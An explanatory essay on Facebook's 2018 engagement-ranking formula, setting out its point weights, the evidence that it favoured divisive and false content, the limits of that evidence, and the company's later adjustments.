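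Facebook measured its success in points. A like earned 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers for how close the people were to each other. Without the multipliers, a family photo with 40 likes and two significant comments would earn 100 points. A post with 5 likes, 10 angry reactions and 30 significant comments from people arguing would earn 955.

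Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, and used the answers to validate and adjust its weights, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Reactions counted for more than likes because they showed "a greater emotional impression", according to a document quoted by Nieman Lab (2021). That impression could be unpleasant, and a staff member warned early on that the weighting could favour controversial posts over agreeable ones, according to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*.

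In tests in August 2018, the change worked by the company's own measures, slowing the decline in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users. Evidence of harm came from other sources. That summer, Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. In the autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed wrote to complain that divisive posts were spreading while other material did poorly. Company researchers also asked political parties about their posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Analysts who examined the content itself found that misinformation, toxicity and violence were unusually common among reshares.

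Each of these sources has weaknesses. Hagey and Horwitz do not mention a comparison group for the user surveys, BuzzFeed had lost traffic and had a commercial interest, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. The strongest evidence is experimental and concerns the part of the formula that raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this part for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content.

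A holdout group of users kept on the old ranking would probably have understated the harm. If parties and publishers write angrier posts because of the new ranking, the holdout group will see angrier posts too. The survey of 69,000 people had a similar limit, because it covered interactions that took place before anyone had a reason to provoke them.

The aggregation rule also weakened the company's attempted fixes. Facebook cut the scores of posts it considered harmful by 50% to 90%, but *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a newsletter article on the leaked documents, notes that scores had no upper limit. A harmful post with 10,000 points would keep 1,000 after the largest cut and still rank above an ordinary post with 200. A rule that excluded harmful posts outright would not have had this weakness, though it would have done more damage each time it misclassified a harmless post.

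In spring 2020 Facebook reduced the weight on expected reshares for civic and health content. When the team responsible proposed extending the change, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing it. But according to the team leader's memo, the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook would thus have judged the fix by the same measure that had caused the problem. In August 2021 the company announced that it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to expected comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company now thought the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics.
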